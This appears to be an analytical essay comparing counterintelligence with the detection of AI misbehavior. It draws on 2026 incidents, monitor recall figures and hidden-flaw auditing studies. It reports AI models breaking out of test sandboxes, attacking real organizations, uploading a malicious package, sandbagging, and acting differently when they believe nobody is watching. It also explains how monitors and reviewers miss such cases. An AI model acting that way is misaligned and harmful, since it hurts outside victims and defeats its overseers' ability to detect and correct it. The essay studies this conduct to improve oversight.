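Inactive spies leave no new traces. Hanssen stopped spying in 1981 for more than four years, and again at the end of 1991 for more than seven, apart from a failed approach to the GRU in 1993. The absence of losses in those years could not have shown that he was loyal or that he would not start again.

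A quiet period is therefore good evidence against some kinds of spy and almost none against others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agency has a spy who betrays its agents and a 10% chance that it has one who only copies war plans, but it does not have both. In a given year, the first has an 80% chance of causing noticeable losses and the second has a 5% chance. If the year passes without noticeable losses, the chance that the agency has the first kind of spy falls to about 2%, and the chance that it has the second rises slightly, to 10.4%.

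## What do the known cases of AI misbehavior leave uncounted?

A company that builds AI systems can keep a *transcript* of each *run*, meaning each attempt by a model at a task. The transcript lists the model's actions and often its written reasoning. If the company becomes suspicious, it can search old transcripts, whereas an intelligence agency can't replay what an employee did at work years ago. But someone has to decide to search, choose which transcripts to include and recognize misbehavior in them, and cases are missed at each step.

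In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, carried out such a search and published enough detail to show what it found and what it at first missed.

### Three incidents in a day, and one more in August

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, then checked whether its own models had done anything similar.

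Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations. Claude had attacked the same company in four of the six, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The instructions in every case said that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, had left a connection open.

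Anthropic's first search, in July, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. One of the runs contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on an "agentic search," in which an AI agent looks for relevant material.

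Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that had them. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity." Anthropic already knew about the fourth incident when this search began.

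| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system |
| April | The earliest of the other three incidents takes place |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts its review and halts its cybersecurity tests |
| July 24 | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic contacts Irregular and the affected organizations |
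| July 30 | Anthropic publishes the three incidents |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| September 9 | Anthropic publishes the fourth incident and the larger search |

The earliest of the first three incidents went undiscovered for about three months, and the fourth for about seven. But Anthropic found the first three within a day of starting to look, so the delays mostly reflect how long nobody looked. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, Anthropic acknowledges that before July it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests were over.

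Neither of the two victim organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion. Elsewhere in the same affair, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but Anthropic learned what its model had done only from its own review. The CIA similarly saw the damage from Aldrich Ames's spying years before anyone identified him.

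### Four incidents divided by what?

Anthropic's count is consistent with very different rates. The next table adds a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute deliberately gave the models internet access, so the number of runs with an open connection is known.

| Runs with harmful action | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's larger search | 1 in 69 million |
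| 6 | 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's July review | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 | Anthropic's runs wrongly connected to the internet | unknown |
| 10 | 122 runs in the UK test, several models | 1 in 12 |
| 9 | 43 runs in the UK test, Claude Mythos 5 only | 1 in 5 |

The first two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, although they describe almost the same misbehavior. The 481 million transcripts include training exercises and the logs of "subagents," to which a model hands parts of a task. Most of these probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. Counting them lowers the rate, just as counting children would lower the rate of known spies in a population. A single run can also produce several transcripts, so the first row divides a number of runs by a number of transcripts.

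The 141,006 runs are a better denominator, but they are runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Neither of Anthropic's two incident reports gives the number that actually had an open connection. If it was 700, Claude attacked outsiders in 1% of the runs where containment had failed. If it was 70,000, the rate was 1 in 10,000. This missing figure matters more than either of the other two for understanding how Claude behaves when containment fails.

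An attack was also probably much more likely in those runs where the model got stuck than in those where it could finish the exercise as intended. In three of the four incidents, the model attacked outsiders only after it got stuck on its assigned target. Claude Opus 4.7 had searched the target without finding the flag. An unreleased research model lost its target when the test system shut the machine down after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried to abandon the task, failed because the command for doing so did not work, and tried seven more times.

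UK AISI ran a single challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. That leaves one of the 79 runs with other models, or about 1%. The overall rate of 8% therefore depends on how many of the runs used Mythos 5. If all 122 had used it, we would expect about 26 such runs instead of ten.

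The numerator also depends on what we count. The UK institute reported one incident made up of ten runs and 19 separate actions. Anthropic reported four incidents made up of seven runs. Anthropic's total is therefore larger than the institute's if we count incidents, but smaller if we count runs.

With so few cases, any of these rates is also very uncertain, especially since the cases are not independent. All seven of Anthropic's runs used exercises from the same outside firm, and four involved attacks on the same company. One more or one fewer badly named fictional target could have changed the total considerably.

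### How often would the same model do it again?

Anthropic's September report also describes a new, simulated exercise modeled on the incidents. The only way to solve it was to go outside the permitted targets, and a second AI system, acting as an auditor, tried to draw out bad behavior. Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the package to PyPI, did at least one seriously harmful thing in 82% of 150 runs, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. This rate does not measure how often the model would repeat its behavior in real test runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did something seriously harmful in 31% and 33% of their simulated runs.

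Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, and that it does not know how often similar conditions arise in real use. The models were also right when they concluded that the exercise was a simulation, so their harmful actions in it may be less worrying than the same actions on the real internet. The comparison between models is more informative than the 82%, although the auditor's design could also affect the comparison.

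Other exercises produced different rates for the same model. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 ordinary programming tasks that it could not complete within its *sandbox*, its sealed working environment, it tried to get out in about 60% of runs. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, it never attacked. In the UK institute's test, on the real internet, the rate was 21%. Each rate describes one set of conditions, so none of them can be taken as the overall rate at which Mythos 5 misbehaves.

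Anthropic did replay parts of the real runs. It restarted the PyPI run from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to uploading the package, and the model went ahead on its next turn about three-quarters of the time. The original decision was therefore not a fluke. But the replays began after the model had reached the internet and come up with the plan, so they can't show how often it would get that far.

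Replays also made the one encouraging result less reassuring. The research model had stopped its attack after recognizing that its target belonged to a real company, and in July Anthropic cited this as a hopeful sign. When Anthropic later replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It was therefore lucky that the model stopped when it did, though it might still have stopped later.

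Some of the runs that nobody counted must have been near misses. If a model was wrongly connected to the internet and did no harm, it may have been well behaved, or it may have found the flag before it had any reason to look elsewhere. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason. A list of break-ins leaves them out, and because break-ins are so rare, we could learn more from the near misses than from the break-ins.

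### A search that another company started

Anthropic had the transcripts of the April incident for about three months and those of the January incident for longer. It searched them because of what had happened at OpenAI. Sudden scrutiny exposed misconduct that normal checks had missed, as it did with Arthur Andersen's clients after Enron. Here, though, there is no comparison group for estimating how much normal checks usually catch.

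The normal checks had found none of the four incidents. If they had the same chance, d, of catching each one, the chance of missing all four would be (1 − d)⁴, which is below 5% when d is more than about 53%. So the checks probably caught fewer than half of such incidents. Even this is too confident, because the incidents had a common cause and one weakness in the checks could explain all four misses.

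The trigger also determined what Anthropic looked for. OpenAI's models had reached the internet and attacked an outside company, so Anthropic searched for models that had done the same. That was a sensible priority because outsiders might have been harmed without knowing it. But about 98% of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access and never reached the second stage. If a model had falsified its results or sabotaged code inside a properly sealed environment, this search would have missed it. Anthropic has other monitors for some of those problems, but this search provides no evidence that such cases exist and hardly any that they don't.

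The phrase "similar or worse severity" also excludes some cases. While its tests were paused, Anthropic checked recent internal ones for escapes and faulty barriers. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources, but it found several configuration errors that models had exploited. None of these led to a break-in, so they aren't among the four incidents. A researcher would want to count them when studying how often models exploit openings rather than how often they cause harm.

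After its incident, the UK institute scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behavior it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In both organizations, a known case prompted a search for more cases like it. Such a search is a good way to find out how far a known problem extends, but a kind of misbehavior that no one has noticed will not prompt one. The known cases will therefore tend to resemble one another more than the unknown ones do, for the same reason that a risk score built on caught spies keeps finding spies of the same type.

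Searching also makes a company look worse than a competitor with equally troublesome models that leaves its old transcripts unread.

### Misbehavior that nobody saw, and misbehavior that nobody recognized

Some misbehavior leaves no reliable record. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. Reading more transcripts more carefully may not help when the transcripts are false, so investigators would need other evidence, such as network logs.

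Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal its actions in the four incidents. This is reassuring about those incidents, but it doesn't show how common concealment is. Anthropic found the incidents by reading transcripts, so it would have been much less likely to find one in which the model had kept the evidence out of its transcript.

All seven of Anthropic's runs belong to a different category, misbehavior that the company had recorded but not recognized. Most of the time it went unrecognized because nobody had read the right transcripts. But reading a transcript doesn't always reveal the misbehavior. During the PyPI run, Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning made them seem harmless.

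People can make the same mistake. Anthropic also monitors the environments in which it trains its models, since faulty ones can teach a model to cheat. In its August post, Anthropic acknowledged that human reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning about an environment as a false alarm, which kept the faulty environment in use for longer. In those cases the misbehavior was on record and a monitor had flagged it, but the reviewers still did not count it as a problem.

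Even after finding the incidents, Anthropic changed its mind about what kind of failure they were. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, meaning a fault in the model's own aims or judgment. It based this on Claude's written reasoning, which indicated that Claude had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own account.

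The main evidence came from a test in which Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's earlier actions, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly treated only three results, about 1%, as signs that it was on the real internet. Asking the copies directly may have made them more likely to answer "real", but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

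Someone counting alignment failures among these six runs would have found few or none in the first report and several in the second, even though no new break-in had come to light among them between July and September. The same can happen with employees. A database of spies will leave out an official who took secret papers home if investigators accept that it was carelessness, then add the official if they later change their minds.

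METR is supposed to provide an independent check. Under the agreement Anthropic announced in September, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first phase was to last eight weeks, but METR appears not to have published its findings by early December 2026. Anthropic did find one more case, the January incident, while preparing for the investigation.

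### Known but not disclosed

The last filter is disclosure, because outsiders can't count misbehavior that a company has recognized but not made public. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Many of these cases therefore became public only four or five months after they happened.

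We can't conclude that OpenAI's agents behaved better from July onward. A list published in October will include few cases from August and September because it leaves out those that take longer to find, a problem called right truncation. OpenAI may also have found more cases from May and June because it examined those months most closely after the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders may not learn of AI misbehavior for months. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

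OpenAI may have been unaware of the breach for some or most of the delay of about three months, so the whole delay shouldn't be described as secrecy. If the company recognized the breach in June, nearly all of the delay was a failure to disclose, but if it recognized the breach in September, nearly all of it was a failure to detect. A failure to disclose calls for a stricter duty to notify victims, and a failure to detect calls for better monitoring. To tell them apart, we need the date the company realized what had happened, as well as the dates of the breach and the notification. All three dates are known for Marta Velazquez, the spy for Cuba.

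Anthropic's reports give such dates for the first three incidents. The company contacted the victims three days after identifying the incidents and informed the public three days after that. That is fast, but Anthropic chose to publish these incidents, and we can't tell from a prompt disclosure how many other cases a company has kept private. I expect nondisclosure to hide more cases of AI misbehavior than of espionage, because a prosecutor who catches a spy has reasons to publicize it, while a company that catches its own model breaking into someone's computers faces embarrassment and possibly a lawsuit.

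Published totals are also a poor way to compare companies because they count different things. OpenAI's 19 cases cover misbehavior by its agents in general, whereas Anthropic's four are all break-ins at outside organizations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's own risk report documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. For the logs to be comparable, companies would also have to agree on what belongs in them, much as PERSEREC wrote five rules for which spies to count.

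An independent review is limited by what the reviewers can see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's account of the risks from its models for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. But if Anthropic had left an incident out of its report, the reviewers could not have learned of it from that report.

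## Can the rate of missed AI misbehavior be measured?

To estimate how much misbehavior a company misses, we need to know what share is caught by its *monitors*, the AI systems that read transcripts and flag suspicious ones. In March 2026, OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how many cases its monitor missed in open-ended real-world use, according to IT Brief UK. The monitor had scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI noted that this test was easier for the monitor.

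OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. By capture–recapture logic, this overlap would imply that the monitor's recall is 100%. But *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI, points out that the overlap is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

### Ninety percent of what?

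In its April 2026 report on the risks of a model called Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a recall figure for a key part of the monitor it uses during training. Anthropic tested it on realistic examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, and it detected about 90% of them.

That figure is a share of the kinds of hack, not of individual acts. Anthropic counted a hack as detected if the monitor flagged it often enough for the company to treat it as a severe problem in training. A model in training may repeat the same trick thousands of times, so a monitor can reveal the trick while missing most instances of it. If the monitor flags only 1% of instances, and its misses are independent, it will still almost certainly flag at least one of 1,000. But if a model sabotages something only once, the same monitor has a 99% chance of missing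 it.

Most of the missed hacks looked like ordinary poor work. In one kind, the model completed only the part of the task that would count toward its grade. In another, it stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it. The monitor classified a third kind as inefficient tool use.

The 90% also applies only to the kinds of hack that Anthropic thought to include. Monitors do worse on unfamiliar problems. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), the better methods caught 39% to 45% of unfamiliar misbehavior on average when set to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless cases. Those methods used a fairly small model, and a large company's monitor would probably do better. Still, *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found that the measured miss rate of a monitor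 OpenAI once used ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on the method used to produce the test cases.

### Between the flag and the human reviewer

Even a perfect monitor could flag a case that no one at the company ever saw. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week, which implies that they process 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Only about 50 a week reach a human reviewer.

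Later filters therefore discard 1,999 of every 2,000 flagged transcripts. Most of these must be false alarms, and no company could have people read them all, but the filters can also discard real cases. GovAI notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag artificial examples of misbehavior, but not how many of those examples would reach a person.

The recall that matters is that of the whole process:

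overall recall = share of activity monitored × share of cases flagged × share that survive the filters × share that reviewers recognize

Each share is calculated only from the real cases that passed the previous stage. Suppose the four shares are 80%, 90%, 70% and 80%. Overall recall is then about 40%, so a company could truthfully report that its monitor catches 90% of misbehavior even though its whole process misses about 60% of cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish each of these shares for artificial cases, along with the time between an attack and its detection. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also calls for a measure of the whole process, with special attention to the performance of human reviewers. No developer appears to have published such a measure for real-world use.

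In principle, a company could estimate how much misbehavior its monitor misses by having people read a random sample of the transcripts it passed, much as tax authorities audit randomly chosen returns. This works for common misbehavior. But if the monitor misses 100 serious cases a week among 100 million transcripts, someone who reads 10,000 of them at random has only about a 1% chance of seeing one.

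### What a company can do with an old transcript

AI companies can study missed cases in ways that counterintelligence agencies cannot, such as testing a new monitor on an old incident. OpenAI has replayed a small set of past internal cases to evaluate a monitoring system. Anthropic checked whether its newer safeguards would have stopped the break-ins of 2026. The filters it released with a later model would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and the filters in its coding product would have blocked two. Its new offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the PyPI incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying.

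These cases are real, which makes them more convincing than artificial ones. But there are only a few, someone had already found all of them, and Anthropic built some of the safeguards after it knew what had happened. Catching these incidents again is weak evidence about how many others the safeguards would miss.

The records can also be incomplete. METR sent a staff member to Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026 to test its internal monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR found a flaw that could cause the company's systems to misclassify an agent's activity, making them much less likely to monitor it. Outsiders would have found the flaw very hard to notice without knowing how Anthropic's systems work.

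A company can also test what would have stopped a model by putting it back in the same situation and changing one detail, whereas Project Slammer could only ask convicted spies what might have stopped them. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorized, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the PyPI incident, hardly changed its behavior when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, and backed down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

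Replays like these can't show how many other cases there are, because investigators must already have a transcript worth replaying. Outside investigators may not be able to replay anything. METR could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### Planting a flaw to see who finds it

Researchers can also build a model with a hidden flaw and ask investigators who don't know what the flaw is to find it. Training can give the model a real flaw, whereas a person whom an intelligence agency asks to pose as a traitor doesn't have a real spy's motives.

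The best-known early experiment of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking and conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. All four also studied the same model, so the experiment is little evidence of how often auditors would find other flaws.

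In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested many more. They planted 14 behaviors, including flattery, making up citations, and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training one model on documents that described it and another on conversations that demonstrated it. They then used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all.

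An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The first two rows of this table cover all the models, and the last two are averages over all the sets of tools:

| Investigation | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| With the most effective tool | 58.0% |
| Easiest models (trained on documents, weaker training against confession) | 51.3% |
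| Hardest models (trained on conversations, stronger training against confession) | 22.2% |

The investigator's recall varied more than twofold with the training method, although the 14 behaviors were the same. Nobody knows which training method, if either, produces flaws as hard to find as those that arise by accident in commercial models. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger investigator would probably find more.

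More information sometimes made the investigator less successful. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it summaries from an automated testing tool, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. In half of those runs it spent some of its effort on ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, and it talked to the model only about a third as much.

### Was the flaw there, and would a sound model pass?

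Recall measured on planted flaws is correct only if the planting worked. *AuditBench* reports that all of its main models showed their planted behavior more strongly than the original model did. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 *AuditBench* models, apparently versions built on a smaller model. Each had to show its flaw in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only seven passed. An investigator that found only those seven flaws would have a measured recall of 54% across the 13 models, even though it had found every flaw that was clearly present.

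This paper introduces a method that retrains a small part of a model to bring out hidden behavior, and it worked on all seven. That is impressive, but seven successes in a row would not be very surprising even if the method worked only two-thirds of the time.

Investigators can also find flaws that aren't there. Every *AuditBench* model had a planted flaw, so the experiment could not show how often the investigator would wrongly accuse a sound one. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tests this. When the instructions forbade a model to deny having a hidden goal, an AI auditor correctly cleared a model with no planted flaw in only 8% of attempts. Under two other sets of instructions, it cleared the model about half the time. The false accusations were typically vague, such as that the model wanted to keep users engaged. An auditor that wrongly accuses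 sound models this often could have excellent recall and still leave a company with mostly false alarms, as the polygraph does at its sensitive setting.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that training a model on one narrow behavior changes a small part of it in a way researchers can often read, while a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. But natural flaws could instead be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to deny them. In the 2026 break-ins, Claude never tried to conceal its actions.

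Success also depends on what the model hides. In another experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below their ability. We can infer little about detecting that kind of concealment from the success rate for finding flattery.

### Forecasting behavior too rare to appear in tests

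Tests can also miss misbehavior because they are small. A company may test a model on thousands of requests and then release it to users who send billions a day. If the model does something dangerous once in ten million responses, the test will almost certainly miss it, but it will happen about 100 times in every billion responses.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to extrapolate from such tests. A single response shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. Researchers can learn more by estimating the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a given request produces the behavior. They can repeat the request many times or, if the behavior is writing a specific text, calculate the model's probability of writing it. Two requests that both produced a harmless answer may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and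 one in a billion.

The method then looks at how the chance for the riskiest request grows as the number of requests increases. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds, Jones and colleagues found that, for large n,

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are positive numbers that they estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test. In other words, each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the logarithm of the probability shrinks by the same factor. Suppose a test of 1,000 requests produces the first two rows of this table. The logarithm (to base 10) has gone from −6 to −4, so it has shrunk by a third, and the forecast assumes it will keep doing so:

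| Requests | Chance for the riskiest request | How we know |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

Even if the model gave 1,000 harmless answers in the test, the forecast is that 100,000 requests will probably include one that produces the behavior about once in every 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts with results from more requests. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the developer false confidence.

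They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, while a simpler statistical method was off by a factor of more than 10,000. Even a rough estimate is useful for a behavior nobody has yet seen.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, far less than the gap between many tests and real use. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did, and a different mix could change the results considerably. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) used a different method to estimate how often models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and its estimates varied substantially with the model and the kinds of requests. The paper also says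 that a simulation OpenAI uses to estimate how its models will behave after release becomes too imprecise when events are rare enough.

Some behavior is hard to measure even for a single request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found requests that produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. Developers can search for such failures instead of waiting for them, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure does not tell them how probable it is.

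These methods also require a way to recognize the behavior. Jones and colleagues looked for particular words or particular answers to multiple-choice questions. Extrapolation can therefore help with misbehavior that a test missed because the test was too small, but not with misbehavior that the monitor would not recognize however often it occurred.

### Thousands of runs, one model

An agency that checks 3,000 employees learns about 3,000 different people, but a company that checks 3,000 runs of one model learns about only that model. Its copies are likely to fail in the same circumstances, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it attacked the same company in four runs.

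If 3,000 independent checks with perfect recall all come back clean, the rule of three puts the rate of misbehavior below about 1 in 1,000. But suppose the checks instead cover 30 situations, repeated 100 times each, and the model either always misbehaves in a situation or never does. The repeats then add no information, so the test amounts to 30 checks and can only show that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 10% of situations.

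The similarity between copies also makes some problems easier to find. Catching one spy usually reveals little about the loyalty of the others, but catching one copy of a model shows the company what every other copy might do in the same situation, and the company can then change them all. However, monitors can also fail together. Claude reviewed the transcripts in Anthropic's largest search, and if it tends to excuse the same things when reviewing as when acting, reading more transcripts won't solve the problem.

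Each new model also makes the old measurements less useful. Researchers had two decades to follow spies who began in the 1990s, but AI companies replace their models within months. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, two newer models did serious harm less than half as often as Mythos 5. When the rate changes this much between models, researchers can't safely assume it will hold for the next one. Anthropic's April report gives less weight to the good record of previous models than earlier reports did.

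The monitoring changes as well. In August 2026 Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents. If it reports more misbehavior in the following months, the models may be misbehaving more, or the company may be looking at more of what they do.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In the PyPI simulation, the two newer models did harmful things only after writing that their environment was simulated.

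### Two readings of a clean search

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incident worse than the four it had already identified. This is reassuring if a model that often did worse things would have left some sign in that many transcripts. Anthropic's April report argues that, given models' abilities at the time, the most worrying kinds of misalignment would leave detectable signs in the training data.

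It also gives some evidence that Mythos Preview could not easily hide its planning. The model did better on complex tasks when it wrote out its reasoning, so it would have struggled to carry out a complicated plan without writing any of it down. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, its performance did not suffer, which suggests that the original wording contained no hidden code.

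On the skeptical reading, the search provides little evidence about a model that can conceal its aims, because its transcripts would look harmless. Suppose a search would catch an openly misbehaving model 99% of the time and a skilled concealer 5% of the time. Finding nothing would then divide the odds that the model is openly misbehaving by 100, but lower the odds that it is a skilled concealer by only a twentieth.

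Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is complete, and it can't rule out misalignment that leaves no sign in the training data. A technical error also let the scoring system see the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, which might have taught the model to keep secrets. The April report's evidence is about Mythos Preview, and companies have since released more capable models. When Anthropic later questioned Mythos 5 about the PyPI incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This is weak evidence that the model aimed to deceive, because its answers were inconsistent in other ways too, but it shows that the model's statements can depend on who it thinks will read them.

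I find the reassuring interpretation convincing for frequent, open misbehavior of the kinds Anthropic searched for. For deliberate concealment, the argument depends almost entirely on whether the models are capable of hiding their misbehavior, and the number of clean transcripts adds very little support.

Two kinds of evidence would considerably strengthen the case that little serious AI misbehavior goes undetected. Investigators could show that they find nearly all hidden flaws in models that are good at hiding them, including flaws nobody planted, without wrongly flagging sound models. Companies could also check their monitors' findings against sources that don't depend on the transcripts, such as network logs and reports from victims. If those sources kept revealing only cases the monitors had already found, it would be hard to believe that the monitors were missing many serious ones.

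The skeptical reading would be stronger if one of those sources revealed a serious case in transcripts that a company had already searched and cleared. It would also be stronger if new models could do complex work without writing down their reasoning, or if their written reasoning stopped matching their actions. A company that keeps its transcripts can search them again whenever it has a better monitor, without waiting for a defector or for a foreign archive to open.
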